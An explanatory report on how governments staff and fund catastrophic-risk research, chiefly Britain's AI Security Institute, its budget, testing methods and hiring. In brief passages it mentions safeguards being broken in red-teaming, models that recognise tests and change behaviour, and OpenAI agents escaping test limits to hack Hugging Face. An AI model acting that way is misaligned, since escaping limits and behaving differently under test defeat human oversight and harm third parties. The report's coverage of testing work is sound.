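# Building government research teams on catastrophic risk: hiring, funding and political attention

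## What are government catastrophic-risk teams, and why employ researchers inside government?

A government catastrophic-risk team is a group of researchers inside government who work on dangers that could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to civilisation. These dangers include engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A few teams run telescopes or laboratories, and some test companies' products, but much of the work is reading, modelling and advising. Most of the evidence on how such teams perform comes from Britain and the United States, and some of it may not apply to countries with other kinds of civil service.

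A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, usually with a low probability in any given year and few or no precedents. The U.S. Code, which compiles federal statutes, defines "global catastrophic risk" more narrowly, as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation across the world. It defines "existential risk" as the risk of human extinction. An earthquake that destroyed one country's capital would meet the broad definition but not the American one.

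A serious danger to a country can be negligible during almost any one politician's term because its yearly odds are low. Jehn reports in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* that volcanologists put the chance of an eruption the size of Tambora in 1815, which caused a "year without summer", at roughly one in six this century. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.2 per cent a year, so a minister who stays in office for four years has a better than 99 per cent chance of leaving before it happens.

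An internal team is a group of researchers who work for a government body, either as employees or on secondment (on loan from another employer). A professor who does the same work on a government grant is an outsider, even if the grant covers their whole salary.

Several kinds of government body have these teams. An AI testing institute examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to find out what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the federal standards agency. An asteroid office, such as NASA's, pays for telescope surveys, tracks the orbits of the objects they find and warns other departments if one is on course to hit the Earth.

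A pandemic office tries to keep the health, defence and research departments working to one plan. It sits close to the head of government, as the one the White House opened in 2023 did, and usually does no laboratory work of its own. A legislature's technology office works for elected members instead of ministers. It explains technical questions to committees that would otherwise depend on lobbyists and departments for answers. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995.

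### Why markets and universities supply too little

Protection from a catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection of anyone else. If an observatory finds an asteroid early enough for a spacecraft to deflect it, people who didn't help pay for the telescope survive along with those who did, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay.

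Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asteroid survey costs $50 million a year and cuts the world's expected losses by $500 million a year. A company that owns a thousandth of the property at risk gains only $500,000 a year from the survey, so it will not fund it. A country with 1 per cent of the property gains $5 million and will not fund it alone either. A country with a quarter gains $125 million, so it comes out ahead even if it pays the whole bill and other countries pay nothing. This is the basic argument for public money, and it may also be part of the reason large, rich states host so many of these programmes.

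Companies pay for some of the research because an AI developer loses customers if its model misbehaves, and a vaccine maker can sell its vaccine. But they have much less reason to study harms that would fall on strangers. A court can make a company pay damages only up to what the company is worth, so its owners would lose no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from one just big enough to bankrupt it. Insurers have good reason to study danger in other fields, but they set their prices from past claims, and catastrophic risks have produced few.

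Universities, which do not need a paying customer, fill part of the gap. But an academic career depends on the judgement of people already established in a field, who referee papers, sit on grant panels and choose whom to hire. A scientist who moves to a subject with few journals and few senior figures loses time, output and reputation, a loss known as the switching cost. Critics of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, also complain that its grant panels rely heavily on preliminary data. Newcomers to a field have little such data, and there may be none to collect on an event that has never happened.

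Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the literature on six such risks for the US government. The evidence on asteroid impacts was good, since craters and telescope observations supply data. There was strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little with which to judge the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. For AI, they found little empirical evidence on either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling. These gaps are what one would expect if funders had neglected the subjects, but they don't prove it, as some of the questions would be hard to answer on any budget. Still, one of the report's main recommendations was a larger and better coordinated programme of federally funded research.

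### Staff, grants, contracts and standing centres

A government that decides to fund research can have its own staff do it (intramural research) or pay universities, companies or other bodies to do it (extramural research). Under a grant, which suits open questions, the scientist typically proposes the question, and officials have little say once they have made the award. Under a contract, which suits well-defined questions, officials specify what they want and a supplier delivers it by an agreed date. Under either arrangement, a department still lacks someone it can call at short notice, such as when a hospital reports an unfamiliar virus outside working hours.

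The United States also uses federally funded research and development centres, a middle option between research inside and outside government. An outside organisation runs each centre for a government department under a long-term agreement. The department gets analysts who know its business and can see sensitive material, and the analysts get steady work without joining the civil service. For example, RAND, a non-profit research institution, operates the *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* for the Department of Homeland Security, and the two agree on each piece of work as a separate task.

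### The arguments for and against having researchers on the payroll

Some of the evidence on catastrophic risk is secret. Intelligence agencies hold much of what their governments know about foreign weapons programmes, and AI companies keep the details of their best models from competitors. IFP, a Washington think tank campaigning for a bigger budget for CAISI, argues that the government has too few experts to give policymakers more than a few high-level, sanitised briefings on frontier AI. It also says that nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's most sensitive networks have exploitable vulnerabilities. Secrecy is a good reason not to rely on university grants, but a weaker reason to prefer civil servants to a federally funded centre, whose analysts can also hold security clearances.

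Speed may be a more important reason to employ researchers inside government. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, a set of country studies, draws on a September 2024 interview with a Homeland Security official. The department had tried commissioning structured assessments of emerging risks from RAND, apparently separately from the review by Willis and colleagues. Ten papers took three to four years, which was too slow for risks that might arrive within five to ten years. This is one official's view of one pilot, and it does not show that the department's own staff would have been quicker.

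IFP's account of events in 2026 makes a similar point about AI. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better at cyberattacks than earlier systems, the White House put together a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The United States already had an internal AI team at the time. IFP blames the size of the team's budget, which may be right, but the episode at least shows that setting up a team is not enough to make a government ready.

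Employing researchers directly also makes a government less dependent on suppliers. Without its own testers, a government has to rely on a developer's account of what a product does, or pay for an assessment by a firm that may want to work for the developer later. Contract researchers face a milder conflict of interest, because the department that receives their findings also decides whether to renew their contract.

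Researchers inside government can also judge outside advice. Even a department that buys in nearly all its research needs someone who can write the specification, tell a good proposal from one that is only well written, and notice when a finished report is wrong. It cannot contract this out completely, because at some point an official has to decide which outsiders to believe. I think this argument would be the hardest to answer if it justified a large laboratory, but it justifies only a handful of competent specialists.

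The most obvious difficulty with employing researchers inside government is pay. Civil service salaries fall well short of what AI companies offer, and IFP accepts that senior researchers would need salaries above the normal federal ceiling. Bureaucracy also puts people off. Government scientists may have to clear a manuscript with their agency before publishing it, which is a drawback for anyone who might want to return to a university.

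Political pressure is harder to measure. Officials who reach an unwelcome conclusion work for the people it embarrasses, whereas academics may lose a grant. Political pressure also affects which questions get asked. In the OECD interviews, an official said that the search for new risks at Homeland Security was driven mostly by what worried senior leaders. Those leaders had little incentive to take on a new risk without extra resources, since they could be blamed if things went wrong.

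Finally, there may not be enough people to hire. CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, describes technical AI expertise as concentrated in a handful of private companies. When specialists are that scarce, hiring one into government may just take them from a company's safety team, and the total amount of safety research may hardly change. This matters less for asteroids or volcanoes, where few companies compete for the same people. The objections about pay and scarcity apply mostly to AI, so a government could reasonably rely on its own staff for one risk and on outsiders for another.

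### What the NIH record suggests

Few studies directly compare government staff with outside researchers, but one large study covers research funded by the NIH. In the 2022 financial year, the NIH spent about $5 billion on research in its own laboratories (intramural) and $39 billion on research elsewhere (extramural). Analysts compared 1,594 intramural awards with 97,054 extramural awards from 2009 to 2019, along with the 621,138 resulting papers.

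They used five measures of output:

- the number of papers;
- the relative citation ratio, which counts citations after allowing for a paper's field and age;
- a machine-learning estimate of how likely a clinical article is to cite the paper;
- the number of citations that clinical articles had actually made;
- the number of papers with at least one such citation.

They then converted all sums to 2015 prices and divided cost by output. They scaled each project's cost to the share of its papers already published, because papers keep appearing after funding ends. A project that had received $1 million and published four of an eventual ten papers would count as having cost $400,000.

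Intramural projects were more expensive on average. They also produced more papers in the early years, close to 1.5 more per project in 2008, but the gap had closed by 2020. On the raw figures, extramural research gave better value for money on papers, the citation ratio and predicted clinical citations. Its advantage was smaller on actual clinical citations, and projects of some lengths showed no advantage.

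The raw figures don't separate the effect of funding type from differences in the science and the scientists, so the analysts adjusted for the topic, the lead researcher's publication record and experience, and the number of collaborators. After these adjustments, per dollar, extramural projects produced more papers and ordinary citations, while intramural projects produced more work that clinical research later used. The pattern held when the analysts paired each intramural project with the most similar extramural one, and when they used the four most similar.

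The data do not support the explanation that NIH scientists work closer to the patient, because the longer intramural projects were less focused on humans than extramural projects of the same length. The analysts suspect, but did not test, that hiring matters, since the NIH can pick scientists whose interests already fit its mission, while universities reward publications. The dollar figures make the universities look slightly better than they should, because the NIH's accounts leave out the universities' own subsidies for the research, notably student labour.

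The general lesson that people tend to produce what their employer rewards probably applies to catastrophic risk too, so a government that wants better decisions more than it wants journal articles has some reason to employ researchers itself. But the size of the advantage does not carry over. Medicine has clinical trials, so there is a published trail from a laboratory finding to its use, whereas a good warning about a pandemic may end up in a confidential memo and leave no citation. NIH senior investigators run established laboratories without applying for grants, and outside reviewers assess their past work about every four years, while a new risk team may have a short budget and no track record. The outsiders in the NIH comparison were mainly at universities and medical schools, but much of the outside expertise on AI is at the companies whose products the government wants to examine.

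### A commissioned assessment: the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The United States tried the outside route for catastrophic risk as a whole in June 2022, when Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the government work out which catastrophes it faced and how it would respond. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) described a fairly strong version. The president would have to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. A senior presidential representative and a deputy head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would co-chair it, and the director of national intelligence would be a member.

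Congress passed a weaker version that December as part of a much larger act. It dropped the committee and instead had the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA coordinate the assessment, in consultation with a long list of other agencies that no longer included the director of national intelligence. Under the U.S. Code, the law gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. A report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, and another every ten years after that.

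The department and FEMA asked RAND's centre to do the analysis. The title page lists nineteen people, and each hazard had one to three specialists. Willis and colleagues searched research databases by keyword and summarised what they found, using only unclassified and non-sensitive literature. This makes the assessment easy to share and check, but it excludes any secret government knowledge about engineered pathogens or nuclear forces.

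They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall, and the other risks to grow because of human activity, though they could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would grow. Some of the estimates are quite precise. An asteroid about 300 metres across, big enough to devastate a country, hits Earth roughly once in 100,000 years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and a literature review cannot narrow that range.

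Going by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, the department published the assessment around the end of October 2024, some ten months after the report to Congress was due. The law then required Homeland Security to add a strategy for protecting civilians to each of the main federal emergency plans. FEMA had to test the strategy in an exercise within a year of that, and a further report to Congress was due within a year of the exercise. But the law set no date for adding the strategy, so the later deadlines might never start to run.

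There is no obvious public sign of either the strategy or the exercise. This is only weak evidence that they do not exist, because FEMA keeps some of its emergency plans off public systems for security reasons. More tellingly, the OECD found in late 2024 that although a specialist team looked for emerging risks to critical infrastructure, no office in Homeland Security was responsible for assessing risk across the whole field, and officials had no robust way of incorporating risk findings into budgets. The department did keep looking for ways to improve. It sponsored RAND's *Institutional Risk Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025), which compared its risk analysis with that of four agencies, including NASA and the nuclear regulator, that had been developing theirs over 50 years.

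In February 2025 GAO, the audit office of Congress, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk problems in government, after reporting on staffing difficulties there for more than a decade. The Act had ordered an assessment without creating a permanent team to be responsible for it, and RAND's task was to deliver a report. The next one is due in December 2033.

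## How did Britain build its AI Security Institute?

In 2023 the British government began its work on AI by recruiting a chair and a handful of researchers rather than by producing a report. It did this without an act of Parliament and before it had settled exactly what the team would do. The team became the AI Security Institute. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge AI models.

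### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as part of an industrial programme. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services. Safety was included mostly as a way to win public trust and speed up adoption. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

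Within two months the emphasis had shifted toward safety. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls a Downing Street meeting in 2023 at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that the pace of development surprised even them. In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, described safety research as a key focus for the months before a global summit that autumn. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the team called itself from September, described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

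On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out its three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. It would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The taskforce's original aims, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, stayed with the department's policy officials. That separation probably helped, since a unit that promotes a technology has a reason to test it leniently.

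### The narrower remit of 2025

The Labour government that followed Sunak's kept the institute, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out plans for the institute to gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the new name as a narrowing of its work.

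The remit shrank, but by less than that headline implies. The founding paper had made the effects of AI on society, including discrimination, one of four priorities for testing. Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after the announcement, left bias to other programmes in the department. But he kept dangers from the models themselves within the institute's scope, alongside misuse by criminals and hostile states, and told it to test models from anywhere, open or closed. The AI Security Institute also continued some of the work on society, later publishing a large study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

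### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to run overall AI strategy. This taskforce is a different body from those of 2023.

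The institute's leadership changed at about the same time. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became its director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director, who returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In September Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

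In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop (2026), writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. She argued that reorganisations take time and money, and that the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments instead of one. The AI Security Institute did end up closer to the prime minister, which may be worth some disruption. There are signs of that disruption. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet MPs, and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. The request was made in July, so the reorganisation and the change of director may explain some of the delay.

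### How many people work there

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the research team's years of frontier AI experience. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported 150 at the end of October. The measure is odd because one veteran counts for as much as several younger researchers, and it doesn't account for how much of their time people give. For example, Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

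Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers at the institute in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at just over 30 in May. The institute's website now gives a figure of more than 100 technical staff, which is the best official count.

The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which seems too low for the whole institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026), which announced that the charity had hired one of the institute's strategists, describes growth from dozens to hundreds of staff over two years. The newspaper may have mistaken the official count of technical staff for the total. That count leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists separately.

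### Reconciling the budget figures

The institute's published budget is £66 million per financial year (April to March). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that in June 2025 the Treasury set aside £240 million for the institute, out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. Highways Magazine gives the period for that £2 billion as 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over four years, £240 million comes to £60 million a year, close to the institute's own figure. The two figures therefore describe largely the same money. Mint cites them side by side, but adding them together would count most of it twice.

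In May 2026, The New York Times put government backing at £360 million, without a breakdown. This total probably combines the £240 million with money for the first three years, from 2023 to 2026. That would put those years at £120 million, most of which the original £100 million would cover. The total is unlikely to include the further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), because the Treasury didn't announce that money until October.

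| Date | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money, no end date | UK government |
| November 2023 | The 2024–25 budget, repeated each year | To the end of the decade, if still needed | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Civil Service World, Highways Magazine |
| May 2026 | £360 million | Not stated, probably from 2023 | The New York Times |
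| Current website | £66 million | Each financial year | AI Security Institute |
| October 2026 | £120 million extra | Not stated | HM Treasury |

The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers, so the annual increase is unclear. If the money covers the three years from April 2027, it adds £40 million a year and takes the annual budget to about £100 million. Spread over a decade, it would add only £12 million a year. The Treasury gave a three-year period for another item in the same announcement, so it may not yet have settled the timing for this one.

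### The October 2026 package and the AI Biosecurity Lab

The Treasury set out its AI plans on 24 October, four days before the Budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The main items add up to about £620 million, and two-thirds of that, £415 million, is for security. The institute gets £120 million, less than a third of the security money. The rest of the security money is split between a National AI Biosecurity Initiative (£165 million), a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure (£70 million) and a programme that uses AI agents in cyber defence (£60 million). Most of the remaining funding will support British AI companies, and £23 million over three years goes to the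 AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs, productivity and living standards.

Of the biosecurity money, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and the other £65 million is for disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures to priority pathogens. According to the government's text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, unlike the AI Security Institute, whose researchers form an internal team. The government expects the lab, like the institute, to attract technical people from industry and universities and to have enough autonomy to move quickly. It intends the lab to have both public and philanthropic funding.

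OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. These in-kind pledges are probably worth less than the same sum in cash, because serving a model generally costs a company less than it charges. The lab's first projects concern diseases, so the bigger risk may be that it builds its tools around two suppliers and then finds it hard to switch. If its main job were to test the two companies' products, the pledges would raise an obvious conflict of interest.

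### What the design choices bought

Having a chair from outside government probably helped most with recruitment, which Hogarth called the taskforce's hardest challenge. He knew the industry as an investor and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. In July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the team would ever attract someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined about six months later. But Hogarth didn't know Whitehall, and he might have managed much less without Rajkumar and Oliver Ilott. Rajkumar worked on the early hiring, and Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, came in as director to lead the civil service side.

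Hogarth had also been an early investor in Anthropic, whose models his team would test. To take the post, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A government that wants a chair from the industry needs someone willing to give up potential gains of this kind.

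Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and this direct link to the prime minister brought access to people and companies. Sunak released Ilott from Downing Street and announced the companies' promise to open their models to the team. Such an arrangement depends on the prime minister's interest and could easily have lapsed when Sunak left office. But Leung became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025 while staying on as the institute's chief technology officer, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports. In November 2026, the institute's directors published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

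Being part of a government department let the team start quickly, without legislation or its own accounts. The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the usual Treasury controls applied, and ministers were accountable to Parliament for what it did. The same arrangement let ministers change the institute's remit in 2025 and move it to another department in 2026. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, partly to give it more power and independence. Two years later, the institute still relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

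The institute has priority on public supercomputers but does not have one to itself. Its researchers first relied on Downing Street's data science team, and the founding paper then promised them priority on the AI Research Resource, a network that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Without this computing power, they could have sent questions to a company's chatbot but would have struggled to retrain models or run large experiments on how they work inside. They can run openly released models on Isambard-AI whenever they like, but they still need a company's permission to examine a model that it keeps on its own servers.

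Voluntary agreements gave the institute permission to test companies' models years before a law could have. In June 2023 leading developers promised early or priority access for research, and nine companies at the Bletchley summit agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Testing before release had begun by February 2024. In return, the companies got free testing by people with security clearances, and they may have hoped to avoid regulation. However, a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and in 2026 the institute learned how much its access depended on decisions in Washington.

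### What the institute has produced

The institute tests models in three main ways. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick estimate of what it can do. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model or break through its safeguards. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, researchers give people a potentially harmful task and measure whether those with AI help do better. Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, which is what a government cares about, but they are presumably the slowest.

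The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung, and more than 30 by December 2025. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered models already on the market and showed that basic tricks could get around their safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of the institute's tests. In 2023 the best models could handle cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they were beginning to complete tasks that normally need ten years' experience or more. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent. In a later comparison, leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

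Few other public bodies could have produced such a series, because it requires repeated access to models from competing companies. The series gives officials a trend to plan around, which a single test or a company's description of its own product would not. But the number of models tested measures activity and is little guide to the quality of the tests.

Use by outsiders is better evidence, because they can choose something else. In April 2024 the institute made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. By that November, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers were using it, and the institute added dozens of ready-made tests. In late 2024 the institute also announced joint tests with its American counterpart of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and in July 2025 it announced an exercise on AI agents with several countries.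 Joint work lets a smaller institute learn the methods without developing them all itself.

Other governments have also copied the institute. Ten countries or blocs had an equivalent by November 2024. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that, after the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Ministers have an interest in saying this, so the Australian centre is stronger evidence of the institute's influence. In Britain, more than 400 civil servants have taken AI training that two of the institute's staff developed, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

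The effect on the models is less certain. The institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and the head of its red team told The New York Times that the developers try to fix them and report back. Yet the team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The fixes may have improved safeguards a lot, but a government should not expect testing to end with a model whose safeguards can't be broken.

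### What the institute cannot do

By design, the institute has no power to delay a release or order a company to fix a fault, which may have made companies more willing to cooperate. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about giving it binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government by stressing its commitment to scientific research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase.

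The institute also has a limited view of how companies build their models. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold training data and other details. This limit matters because a test shows only how a model behaves during the test. The institute studies whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The more often they do, the less testers can learn without information about the training.

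Much of the AI Security Institute's work stays private. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute acknowledged that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has good reason to withhold a method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot, but secrecy also stops outside scientists from checking the tests and keeps the public from learning which companies were slow to fix a problem. The institute could publish more about whether and how quickly developers responded without revealing its methods.

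In September 2026 the weakness of voluntary access became public. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He also acknowledged that a country relying on foreign technology could not assume any arrangement was permanent. Parliament could require companies that sell AI in Britain to submit their models for testing, but the companies would still face a difficult choice if the American government told them not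 to.

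## How can a government hire experts whom companies pay far more?

The AI Security Institute has hired researchers who could earn several times as much at an AI company. It pays more than the civil service normally does, but this makes up only a small part of the difference. It also has to hire people before they accept another job and offer them something companies can't.

### The size of the pay gap

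Most offers from the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The New York Times reports that only senior leaders can earn more. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, £145,000 is about $195,000. The top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff, was almost the same in Washington in 2025, at $195,200, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote that 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

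The fairest comparison is with similar work in the same city. In mid-2026 Anthropic advertised an AI safety research job in London, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, at £260,000 to £370,000. The bottom of that range is about 80 per cent above the institute's normal ceiling, and the top is two and a half times the ceiling. Such jobs usually include equity as well as salary. Another job at Anthropic, with a salary of £250,000 to £270,000, included equity.

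Stock awards at AI companies can be worth more than salaries. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in a single quarter, when it had about 5,300 employees. That is about $1.3 million per employee per year, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

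These averages are a poor guide to what a typical researcher takes home, because Anthropic's figure includes payroll taxes and benefits, and a few very large awards probably pull both averages up. But even without the stock, Anthropic spends about $460,000 a year per person, more than twice the top of the General Schedule. The European Union's AI Office pays less than the British institute. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found recent postings at $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax.

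| Employer | Yearly pay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | Salary and allowance, most staff | AI Security Institute |
| US government | Up to $195,200 | General Schedule salary, Washington, 2025 | Salvador and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000 | Salary in 2025 postings, lightly taxed | Transformer |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Advertised pay, safety research | Anthropic |
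| Anthropic, all staff | About $1.3 million | Average cost, including stock and taxes | TechRadar |
| OpenAI, all staff | $1.5 million | Average stock award only | The Decoder |

### Where the hiring process loses people

Somebody has to approve a post before a team can advertise it. In July, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 jobs during 2027, but the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment because the EU had not yet agreed its 2027 budget. A researcher with a firm offer from a company is unlikely to wait for a budget vote. Salvador and colleagues, who favour looser rules in the United States, argue that strong legal protection against dismissal makes agencies there reluctant to hire unless they are desperate, but their work does not measure the effect.

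A complicated application process can put people off. Candidates for the AI Office had to fill in the Commission's form and register in a separate database run by the EU's personnel selection office. When a vacancy arises, the Commission searches the forms and may invite the best matches to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test. Passing the test does not guarantee a job, and an experienced AI researcher could reasonably doubt that such a test is relevant to the work.

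Selection rules meant to make hiring fair can also hide expertise. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the AI Security Institute, told GovInsider that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to identify niche technical talent. In a small field, an assessor who knows a candidate's name can look up their papers and software, which may be better evidence than an application form. A standard panel asks everyone similar questions, and generalist members may not be able to tell a good technical answer from a confident one. The rules do protect against favouritism, which is a danger when the people in a field all know one another.

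The institute's own process for programme managers relies more on specialists. Candidates submit a CV and a short note, have a screening interview, and do a take-home exercise, which they discuss with someone already in the same job. They then have behavioural interviews and interviews with senior leaders. This process should be better at finding skilled people, but it has five stages after the application, so candidates could accept other offers before it ends.

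The AI Security Institute also requires Security Check clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. Its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) sets the same condition for a technical post. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so for many foreigners residence is the harder obstacle. The rule seems to allow some flexibility, since the head of the institute's red team is a 25-year-old American who came after studying at Harvard. Vetting can also prevent a government from fully using experts it has already hired. Wallich said that experts without a long history of British residence may be unable to share their knowledge in classified settings.

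Even after an agency has chosen someone, the offer can take months. The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. By April 2026, it had sent agencies lists of more than 700 candidates who had passed its checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. In May it had made about 200 hires, but only about 10 had started work. That number reached about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, as FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports. Most of the early delay came after selection, while personnel offices prepared offers and agencies set up new staff.

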